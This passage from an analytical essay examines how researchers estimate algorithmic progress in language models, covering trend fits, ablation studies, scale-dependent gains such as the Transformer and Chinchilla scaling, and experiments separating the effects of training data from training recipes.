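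Suppose, for example, that each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a score. In any year, a big laboratory uses 16 times the compute of a small one, which is four doublings, and its algorithms are twice as good, which is equivalent to one more. The big laboratory therefore leads by five points. Someone who can see only the scores and the compute will conclude that each doubling of compute adds 1.25 points. Over the next year, both laboratories quadruple their compute and both sets of algorithms become twice as good, so both scores rise by three points. The observer attributes 2.5 of those points to the two doublings of compute and the remaining half point to algorithms. At 1.25 points per doubling, half a point implies that algorithms improved 1.3-fold, when the true gain was 2-fold.

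Now suppose the big laboratory's algorithms are half as good as the small one's. The big laboratory then leads by only three points, so each doubling of compute seems to add 0.75 points. Of the next year's three points, the observer credits 1.5 to compute and 1.5 to algorithms. At 0.75 points per doubling, the 1.5 points credited to algorithms look like a 4-fold gain, although the true gain is still 2-fold.

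Both situations are plausible. A company that can assemble the largest training sets probably has good engineers in general, which would make the published estimate too low. But a company with better methods can beat its rivals without the largest training run, and may stop scaling up once it has, which would make the estimate too high.

Whitfill simulated the error using the actual dates and training-set sizes from the language study, with a true improvement of 45 per cent a year. The method estimated 16.5 per cent a year when the hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with training-set size, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. Over the full range of correlations he tried, the estimates were up to about four times too high or too low. The exact results depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

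Whitfill also offers a speculative reason to think the published estimate is too high. The data exponent, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale, but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so if 0.37 is right and b is unchanged, the estimate is about nine times too large. He calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

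One such reason is that the preferred fit sets the irreducible loss to zero, while the experiments estimated it. If most of the loss is irreducible, a 10 per cent cut in the reducible part may be only a 3 per cent cut in the total, whether the cut came from more data or from a year's progress. The fit would then underestimate both b and β by about the same factor, so their ratio would barely change. The team did test a version with an irreducible loss and got similar exponents, but that fit put the irreducible loss at about zero, so the test is weak evidence either way. The full ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the nanoGPT speedrun, because it would leave algorithmic progress of little more than 10 per cent a year, far below the speedrun's 1.6-fold a year.

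In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories was clearly false. He reports that Whitfill also found an error in the paper's code, but that the team's correction barely changed the numbers. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely because different approaches point to it, but he acknowledges that these approaches share many weaknesses.

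### Measuring the value of compute within one family

A more recent study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of the problem by estimating the value of compute only from groups of models that share a training recipe. Models within a group have no hidden differences in algorithms that could be mistaken for differences in scale.

The researchers first needed a measure of performance that works for both weak and strong models. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. An exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers in a similar way, as long as enough of them have some papers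 in common. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method does not use release dates or compute to estimate capability.

They then modeled each model's capability as k × ln(training compute) plus a remainder, which they treated as the quality of the model's algorithms. They estimated the slope k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, the remainder rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

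Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the observed gain.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in required compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because they can't explain why its slope is so low, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Their other choices change the estimate less. It is 5-fold a year if they include distilled models, and 9-fold if they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

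The method removes the bias that differences between laboratories would introduce into k, but its estimate of k rests on twelve models from one company. It also assumes that k has not changed over time, and the team had too little data to test whether gains grow with scale. The figure of 6-fold a year does not simply correct the earlier 3-fold, because the earlier study measured loss, while this one uses benchmarks, which also reflect gains from later stages of training. Ho's best guess for all training combined is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

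### Smoothness is an assumption of the fit

None of these rates shows that progress was steady. The team chose an equation in which the factor e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) shrinks by the same percentage every year, so fitting it would have produced a single annual rate even if the Transformer had been the decade's only advance.

Such an equation can also fit jumpy data well. Suppose efficiency stayed constant for five years, jumped 22,000-fold overnight, then stayed constant for another five. If researchers published models evenly over the decade, a straight line through the logarithm of efficiency would still account for 75 per cent of its variation. With three equal jumps that split the decade into four equal parts, the line would account for 94 per cent.

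The fit itself is even less informative about the shape of progress. The preferred equation accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation in loss among models that were not used to fit it, but most of that comes from model size, data and the choice of test. Removing algorithmic progress from the equation raises the squared prediction error by only about 30 per cent, from 0.049 to 0.063. By that measure, the time trend accounts for about three of the 91 percentage points, so it is hard to tell from the fit whether the trend is smooth or stepped.

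Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models, most of them from the later years, to estimate each year separately. They would have preferred separate yearly effects if they had had enough data, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

Three tests would be more informative:

- **Year-by-year effects.** Instead of one rate, the fit would estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year. Steady progress would produce roughly equal steps, while rare insights would produce a few large steps among small ones.
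- **Breaks in the trend.** The fit would allow a sudden change at an unknown date. It should distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of speed, because a single discovery predicts a jump, while a discovery whose gain grows with compute predicts faster progress for years afterwards.
- **Leftover errors around 2017.** If a smooth curve runs through a jump, models published just before it will look worse than predicted and models published just after it will look better.

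Neither the image study nor the language study estimates yearly effects or reports the errors of its fitted trend by date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* does include a simple test for a break in the trend, which splits the period at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimates separate rates before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The researchers found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and noted that the test could easily miss a smaller one.

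A break in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, is only weak support for Yudkowsky. The earliest Transformer of the standard language-model type in the data dates from 2018. If it had caused the break, the split at the start of 2018 should have shown a difference of similar size, and it did not. The team also had little data from before 2017, so the estimated rate for the early period is unreliable, and the most striking of five splits will tend to look impressive by chance. A change in measurement could also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Around the time of the first GPT models, researchers moved from predicting whole words to predicting word fragments. In one older network, that change alone cut perplexity, a standard measure of error calculated from the loss, by about 30 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a year of algorithmic progress.

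The rate of progress was, if anything, slightly higher after 2018 than before, so the results also don't support the idea that progress faded once the Transformer had arrived. However, they don't show that progress would have continued without it. When the team fitted the equation to the other architectures alone, the central estimate was again about nine months, but the interval was wide enough to include no progress at all.

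Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate of their capability scores, without fixing its date in advance. The procedure placed it in April 2024, when the growth of the best models' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold change they had set as their threshold. On artificial data with no acceleration, the procedure still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, so a result just below the threshold is weak evidence of acceleration. The scores also combine the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs, and nearly all the later gain came from reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. Subtracting the contribution of training compute and then looking for breaks would test algorithmic progress more directly.

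## Testing innovations one by one and at several scales

In an ablation, researchers take a working network, replace a newer part with an older one, and train it again. They do this to find out which changes lowered the required compute, which a fit to published models cannot show. If they repeat the ablation at several training budgets, they can also see whether the part matters more as networks grow.

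### How an ablation works

1. Choose a baseline network and a target loss.
2. Swap one component for its older counterpart and leave everything else alone.
3. Retune the learning rate, because a setting that suits the new component may cripple the old one.
4. Train the altered network on the same text and record how much compute it needs to reach the target.
5. Divide that by the baseline's compute. The result is the compute-equivalent gain of the newer component.

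Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. This is an easy target, because a network with that loss typically gives the correct token a probability of only about one in 200.

| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the values inside the network) after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87× |
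| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

No single change reached a factor of two.

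### Why single gains do not multiply

Multiplying these numbers together overstated the combined gain when Gundlach and colleagues tested it. They built a "Retro" Transformer, with the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule all reverted at once. The single gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

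Their explanation is that parts from the same era work better together. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a modern engine in a modern car would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through networks of many sizes. When the team compared individual training curves instead, the same four changes gave 2.7, much nearer to 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM was 5.9.

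Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hardly any interaction between innovations. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. In the smaller network, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84, rotary encoding 1.87, and FlashAttention, which mainly saves time on the chip, 1.06. The product of these gains is 3.65, close to the 3.48 measured with all three together. The results may differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues because Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to a plain network, while Gundlach and colleagues put old parts into a modern one.

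### Few published changes survive a fair comparison

These experiments tested components that the field kept, but most proposals do much worse. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase. They trained a model with each change on the same text with the same settings, usually with close to the baseline's 223 million parameters. They then measured loss, performance on three language tasks after further training, and translation quality.

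Most of the changes didn't meaningfully help. The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838. SwiGLU brought it down to 1.789, and RMSNorm to 1.821 while running slightly faster. The Switch Transformer, a kind of mixture-of-experts, reached 1.758 with about five times as many parameters but a similar number of operations. The changes that helped tended to be minor, make the network larger or slower, or have originally been developed in the same code.

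Narang and colleagues checked whether they had implemented the other techniques badly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementations were correct. To test whether poor tuning was the problem, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the disappointing designs. Only two beat the initial configuration, and the best still had a higher loss than the baseline after the same number of steps (2.265 versus 2.182). They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code and task their inventors used.

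Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, which tested 19 newer changes in a network of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starts to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varies by chance. Six changes looked better than the baseline. Only two remained after a correction for running so many tests, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

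There are therefore far fewer working improvements than published ones. This is evidence against progress being roughly proportional to the number of papers, but it is compatible with slow accumulation, because a new proposal has to improve on what the field has already adopted. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used, for example, already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, both of which had done well in the Google tests.

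These comparisons can also miss useful changes, because a change that fails in a small network may help in a large one. Zhao and colleagues found that two changes, HyperConnections and AttnRes, hurt performance, but the teams that developed them reported benefits in much larger mixture-of-experts networks. The gains from promising changes may also grow with network size. Seven that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 at 1.2 billion. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and a baseline run that scored low by chance would make all seven look better.

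Their results also suggest that loss can be a misleading measure of gains. When they replaced the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function, loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points.

### When the gain depends on scale

The scaling laws of the two methods tell us how the gain changes with compute. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with some smaller (or larger) amount C′, where

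b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). The gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant when α and β are equal and grows with compute when β is larger than α. It scales as the new method's compute raised to the power β/α − 1, as in the opening section.

For example, take an old method with a = 40 and α = 0.08, and a new one with b = 80 and β = 0.10. The gain is (1/2)^10 × C^0.2.

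| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.65 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 0.4× |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.52 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8× |
| 10²⁵ | 0.40 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 98× |

Somebody who tested the new method at 10¹³ FLOP would reject it, and somebody who tested it at 10¹⁵ would see no difference, but the same method saves 99 per cent of the compute in the bottom row of the table. This is why Gundlach and colleagues think a shortage of compute would make such innovations harder to discover as well as less useful.

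Sanderson and colleagues looked for this pattern in their two networks. They expected layer normalization and rotary encoding to help at any scale, and two modified forms of attention to help mainly at large scale.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Those two with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
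| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They read the results as support for their scheme, but the support is thin. Neither form of attention reached a gain above 1, and the gains that were meant to hold at every scale shrank by between a quarter and a half when the network roughly doubled in size. The entry for sparse attention in the larger network is also puzzling, because its lowest loss was 3.418, well below the unmodified network's 3.542, which should have produced a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. Two sizes so close together also can't establish a trend.

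### The LSTM and the Transformer at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues ran a more thorough test. They trained families of networks ranging from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate for each family. They kept the lowest loss at each level of compute across all the training curves, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

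| Network | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The Transformer's line is much steeper. At the easy target loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a loss of 4.4 it needs 29 times less. The figure of 29 probably already depends on a short extrapolation. The fitted line implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ (using the approximation C ≈ 6ND). At 2017 training budgets, the line gives a gain of about 77 times.

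Sanderson and colleagues reached an estimate of similar magnitude by another method, using the translation results that Google published with the original Transformer in 2017. The best earlier system for English to French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times less. The larger Transformer performed about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that had used 52 times as much compute. They estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. The upper end is generous, because an ensemble combines several separately trained networks and so needs a lot of compute to get a good score.

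Earlier studies disagree about how much the slope depends on architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who also found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling. They also cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who each found little change in slope between architectures.

The other changes had little effect on the slope. A Transformer trained with SGD improved with scale at about the same rate as one trained with AdamW. The modern and Retro lines are also nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as scale-invariant. But if we take both fitted lines literally, the modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro one would roughly double between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023. That increase is much smaller than the one in the LSTM comparison, but larger than the 1.33-fold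 gain the team assigns to all four changes.

### A mistaken rule, corrected in 2022

The other large scale-dependent gain came from changing the sizes of networks and training sets, without adding a new component. Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger network, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow about equally. People call the newer rule "Chinchilla scaling", after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

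Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the mistake cost. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Then they compared the two rules at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Kaplan's rule gives a network of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.22. The better rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12. A network balanced by the better rule could have reached 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the correction reduces the compute needed for that loss by a factor of 3.7.

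At other budgets, their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the corrected balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

This explains much of the two-year delay. In the range Kaplan's team tested, the two rules lead to similar networks, so the mistake wastes almost no compute. The waste became large only as compute budgets grew.

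Later researchers traced the error to three features of the original experiments. The networks were small. When counting parameters, the team left out the embedding table, which turns each token into numbers and makes up a large part of a small network. The learning rate also rose gradually over a warm-up phase of fixed length, which took up a larger share of short runs than of long ones.

It is hard to say whether this counts as an insight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as the one serious exception to developers always having kept their settings roughly right. On that view, the gain came largely from correcting a mistake, and a developer who had ignored the 2020 advice would have gained less. Gundlach and colleagues concede that they don't know which rule most developers followed. Still, finding the mistake took careful experiments at a scale where it had begun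 to matter, which fits the view that growing compute makes discoveries possible.

### Adding up the gains

Putting these results together, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
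| Scale-invariant changes, including 2× for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore supply 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Their combined effect is more certain than the split between them. The experiments compared the LSTM with a well-balanced early Transformer, which gives a gain of about 1,300-fold, and the team divided this by 3.7 to remove the effect of the balance. If the balance contributed a factor of more than 3.7, the figure for the Transformer would be smaller, but the product of the two would stay the same.

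Commentators often quote larger totals from earlier versions of the study. The conference listing from Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930. Epoch AI reports more than 20,000, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²². MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, summarised an early version and put the share of the two main changes at 91 per cent, also at a larger budget. That share has barely changed between versions, even though the total has changed a lot.

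The current total, equivalent to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate from published models by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), small innovations nobody tested, or an error in the extrapolation could account for the gap. The team doesn't claim to know which, as a co-author said in reply to a comment titled *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*. The co-author added that the study measures gains in loss and doesn't cover what improved models' wider capabilities.

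Small networks gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. A company with a data centre gained perhaps a hundred times more from the same papers than a university group with a few chips.

### Progress relative to what?

The measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. The same series of mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a dense Transformer. In the formula, the gain over the LSTM rises with the newer network's compute to the power β/α − 1, or about 0.39 with the fitted exponents. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by roughly 70 per cent a year, close to the published 63 per cent. A dense Transformer's line is assumed to have the same slope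 as the mixture-of-experts line, so the power is zero and the gain stays at 2.

Both rates describe the same networks with the same losses. Effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year when measured against the dense Transformer, the same as actual compute, and 6.7-fold when measured against the LSTM, because actual growth is then multiplied by 1.63. A forecaster who attributes the extra 63 per cent a year to new ideas, and expects it to continue after compute budgets stop growing, will be wrong, because no new ideas produced it.

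A comparison with an old method can show how far the field has come, but an estimate of what the next innovation will add should use the best current method as its baseline.

The estimate of zero progress against the dense Transformer assumes that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues put that gain at 7 to 11 times and expect it to be largest in very large networks. Their 11 is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways. Their 7 comes from a speed-up that Google reported for the Switch Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues based their figure of 2 on several comparisons, but they also note that the gains from newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale. If so, progress against the dense Transformer has not been zero.

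Economists have begun to build scale dependence into their models, which usually set capability equal to A × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this equation as refuted and offers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) is more cautious and counts the results as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future. That caution seems right to me, because so much of the total comes from extrapolation.

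### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM runs stop at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the headline figures are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. A gain of 1,300 means that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the Transformer. That is eight orders of magnitude more than any LSTM run in the study used, and nobody knows whether the LSTM's scaling line stays straight that far.

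Over such a distance, small errors in slope cause very large errors in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they held the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the fitted coefficient fixed, which also moves the curve away from the losses they had measured, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain. The finding about shares is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of the total, although it assumes that the lines stay straight.

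Fogelson, the study's second author, says the results would be interesting even if the total were wrong by a factor of ten, because even a modest difference in slope makes gains depend on scale and the measured rate depend on the reference. He is right about the mathematics, but whether growing compute explains most of the progress or only some of it depends on the size of the difference.

A larger experiment could narrow this down without a frontier budget. On the fitted line, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP would reach a loss of about 4.02. If the true gap in exponents is 25 per cent smaller than the fitted one, the loss would be about 3.92. A difference of 0.1 should be easy to measure. Karpathy's first nanoGPT run used close to 10¹⁹ FLOP, although LSTMs use modern chips less efficiently.

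Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The LSTM's slope depends on its settings, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have written very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate at many sizes, found that removing dropout (a safeguard against memorising the training text) cut the loss of one network from 6.5 to 5.9, and checked that two layers did worse than one at every size. But one inherited setting might still matter. During training, the error signal reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the Transformer could learn from passages of 128. If longer-range patterns become more important at lower losses, this limit would flatten the LSTM's line.

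Such a surprise has happened before. Researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam-type optimizers for training Transformers, but settings found later nearly closed the gap.

The list of small improvements is also incomplete. In the study, the four reverted components account for a factor of just 1.33, but the nanoGPT speedrun, which started from a Transformer, cut training compute nearly 14-fold by early 2025 at a fixed, small size. Some of those tricks came after 2023, and some may work only in the contest. Even so, the gap suggests that many minor changes, each too small to be included in an ablation study, add up to much more than the tested ones. If they account for the entire missing factor of 6.5, the two large changes contribute about 72 per cent of the logarithm of the gain instead of 88. That is still most of it, but it leaves a good deal more to the many researchers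 Christiano describes.

Training compute is also a narrow measure of what a component does. RMSNorm saves little compute in these tests, but Gundlach and colleagues note that it makes training more stable. A large run that collapses halfway wastes the compute already used, as the failed runs of Zhao and colleagues illustrate on a small scale. A test at 3.6 million parameters will rarely reveal the risk of such a collapse.

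Finally, the reconstruction stops in 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that followed, and Gundlach and colleagues say that these may have scale-dependent effects of their own. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Gains that grow only with compute cannot explain that improvement, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier cause.

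## Separating better algorithms from better data and better hardware use

The trend studies attribute to algorithms any improvement that extra training compute does not explain. This includes gains from new architectures, optimizers and training recipes, which are algorithms in the ordinary sense. It also includes gains from better training text, which lets the same network learn more from each token; from distillation, which gives a small model the benefit of a larger one's training; and from engineering that keeps chips busy, so that each hour of rented hardware performs more operations.

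How much of each ends up in an estimate depends on the units:

| What the study measures | Better learning algorithms | Better data, including distillation | Better hardware use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed to reach a loss on a fixed text | Included | Mostly left out | Left out |
| FLOP needed to reach a benchmark score | Included | Included | Left out |
| Dollars needed to reach a benchmark score | Included | Included | Included, along with cheaper chips |

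Better data may therefore explain some of the gap between the 3-fold a year estimated from loss and the higher rates estimated from benchmarks.

The relative contributions of algorithms, data and hardware use matter to forecasters because each requires different work and has different limits. A new architecture requires someone with an idea and enough compute to test it. A better collection of text requires scraping, filtering and, increasingly, paying doctors, programmers and other specialists to write examples. A rich company can commission all of this work. But filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and gains from better hardware use stop when the chips are fully busy.

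The mix also affects whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a shortage of training compute might slow data-driven progress less than progress in scale-dependent algorithms. Developers could perhaps improve models quickly just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the opposite worry, that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow the loop but not stop it.

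### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment designed to separate the effect of data from other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one openly published training recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select web text likely to improve a model.

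They trained networks at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several network sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they compared the networks on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, they took a score that the 2019 combination reached and found the least compute at which a newer combination reached it.

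| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Recipe alone | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The new text alone gives a 12.0-fold gain and the new recipe alone gives 3.7-fold. Together they give 15-fold (1.57⁶), far below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. The new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 once the new text is in place, while the new text adds a factor of about 4 if the recipe comes first. In a Shapley calculation, which averages over the two orders, the text accounts for 72 per cent of the logarithm of the gain and the recipe for 28 per cent.

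Yet Patel and Han also report that improvements in algorithms and data hardly interact. They trained all 49 pairings of seven training recipes and seven text collections, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text collection accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The grid compares the scores that combinations reach with the same compute budget, while the compute-equivalent gain compares how much compute they need to reach the same score. Improvements that add to the score imply compute-equivalent gains that multiply only if each doubling of compute raises every combination's score by the same number of points.

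Suppose that the new text adds six points and the new recipe three at 10¹⁹ FLOP, for nine in total, but that the recipe adds only half a point below 10¹⁸ FLOP. A network with both improvements can match the old score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The recipe barely helps at that budget, so the joint saving is hardly larger than the saving from text alone. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, though Patel and Han expect some recipe gains to depend on scale. Noise may also contribute, because each cell of the grid comes from one training run, and a good fit across 49 cells can still miss a shortfall in the one corner that determines the joint gain.

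The networks were small, since 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. A run of that size doesn't use up OpenWebText, but a much larger one would have to repeat it many times, so a bigger collection would be more valuable. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and they say that dozens of passes through a small, clean collection work worse than fewer passes through a larger, rougher one.

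The recipe's 3.7-fold gain probably understates what model research has achieved. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of this research may have been to make large training runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out. Mixture-of-experts, better-placed normalization and FlashAttention ease these problems, but much of their benefit appears only at model sizes that Patel and Han did not train. Their method also doesn't count changes that make a finished model cheaper to use.

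Some text collections suit the chosen test better than others. The Pile, which mixes web pages with medical papers, code and patents, did worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with general questions in English. A coding test would probably have ranked the collections differently. The 12.0-fold figure therefore partly reflects how well the newer text suits OLMES.

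Patel and Han also left out synthetic text, expert-written examples and reinforcement learning, which they credit with much of the progress of the last two years. These omissions and the small scale help explain why their estimate of 1.57-fold a year is well below most others.

### The case that data did most of the work

A year earlier, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) had proposed much the same experiment, with recipes and data from 2022 and 2025. Millidge expected data to account for most of the gain.

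Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3's performance using the kind of data Llama 2 had would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. In his view, newer models do better largely because their training resembles the tests, and they may well be worse at things nobody measures, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008.

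He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from AI laboratories.

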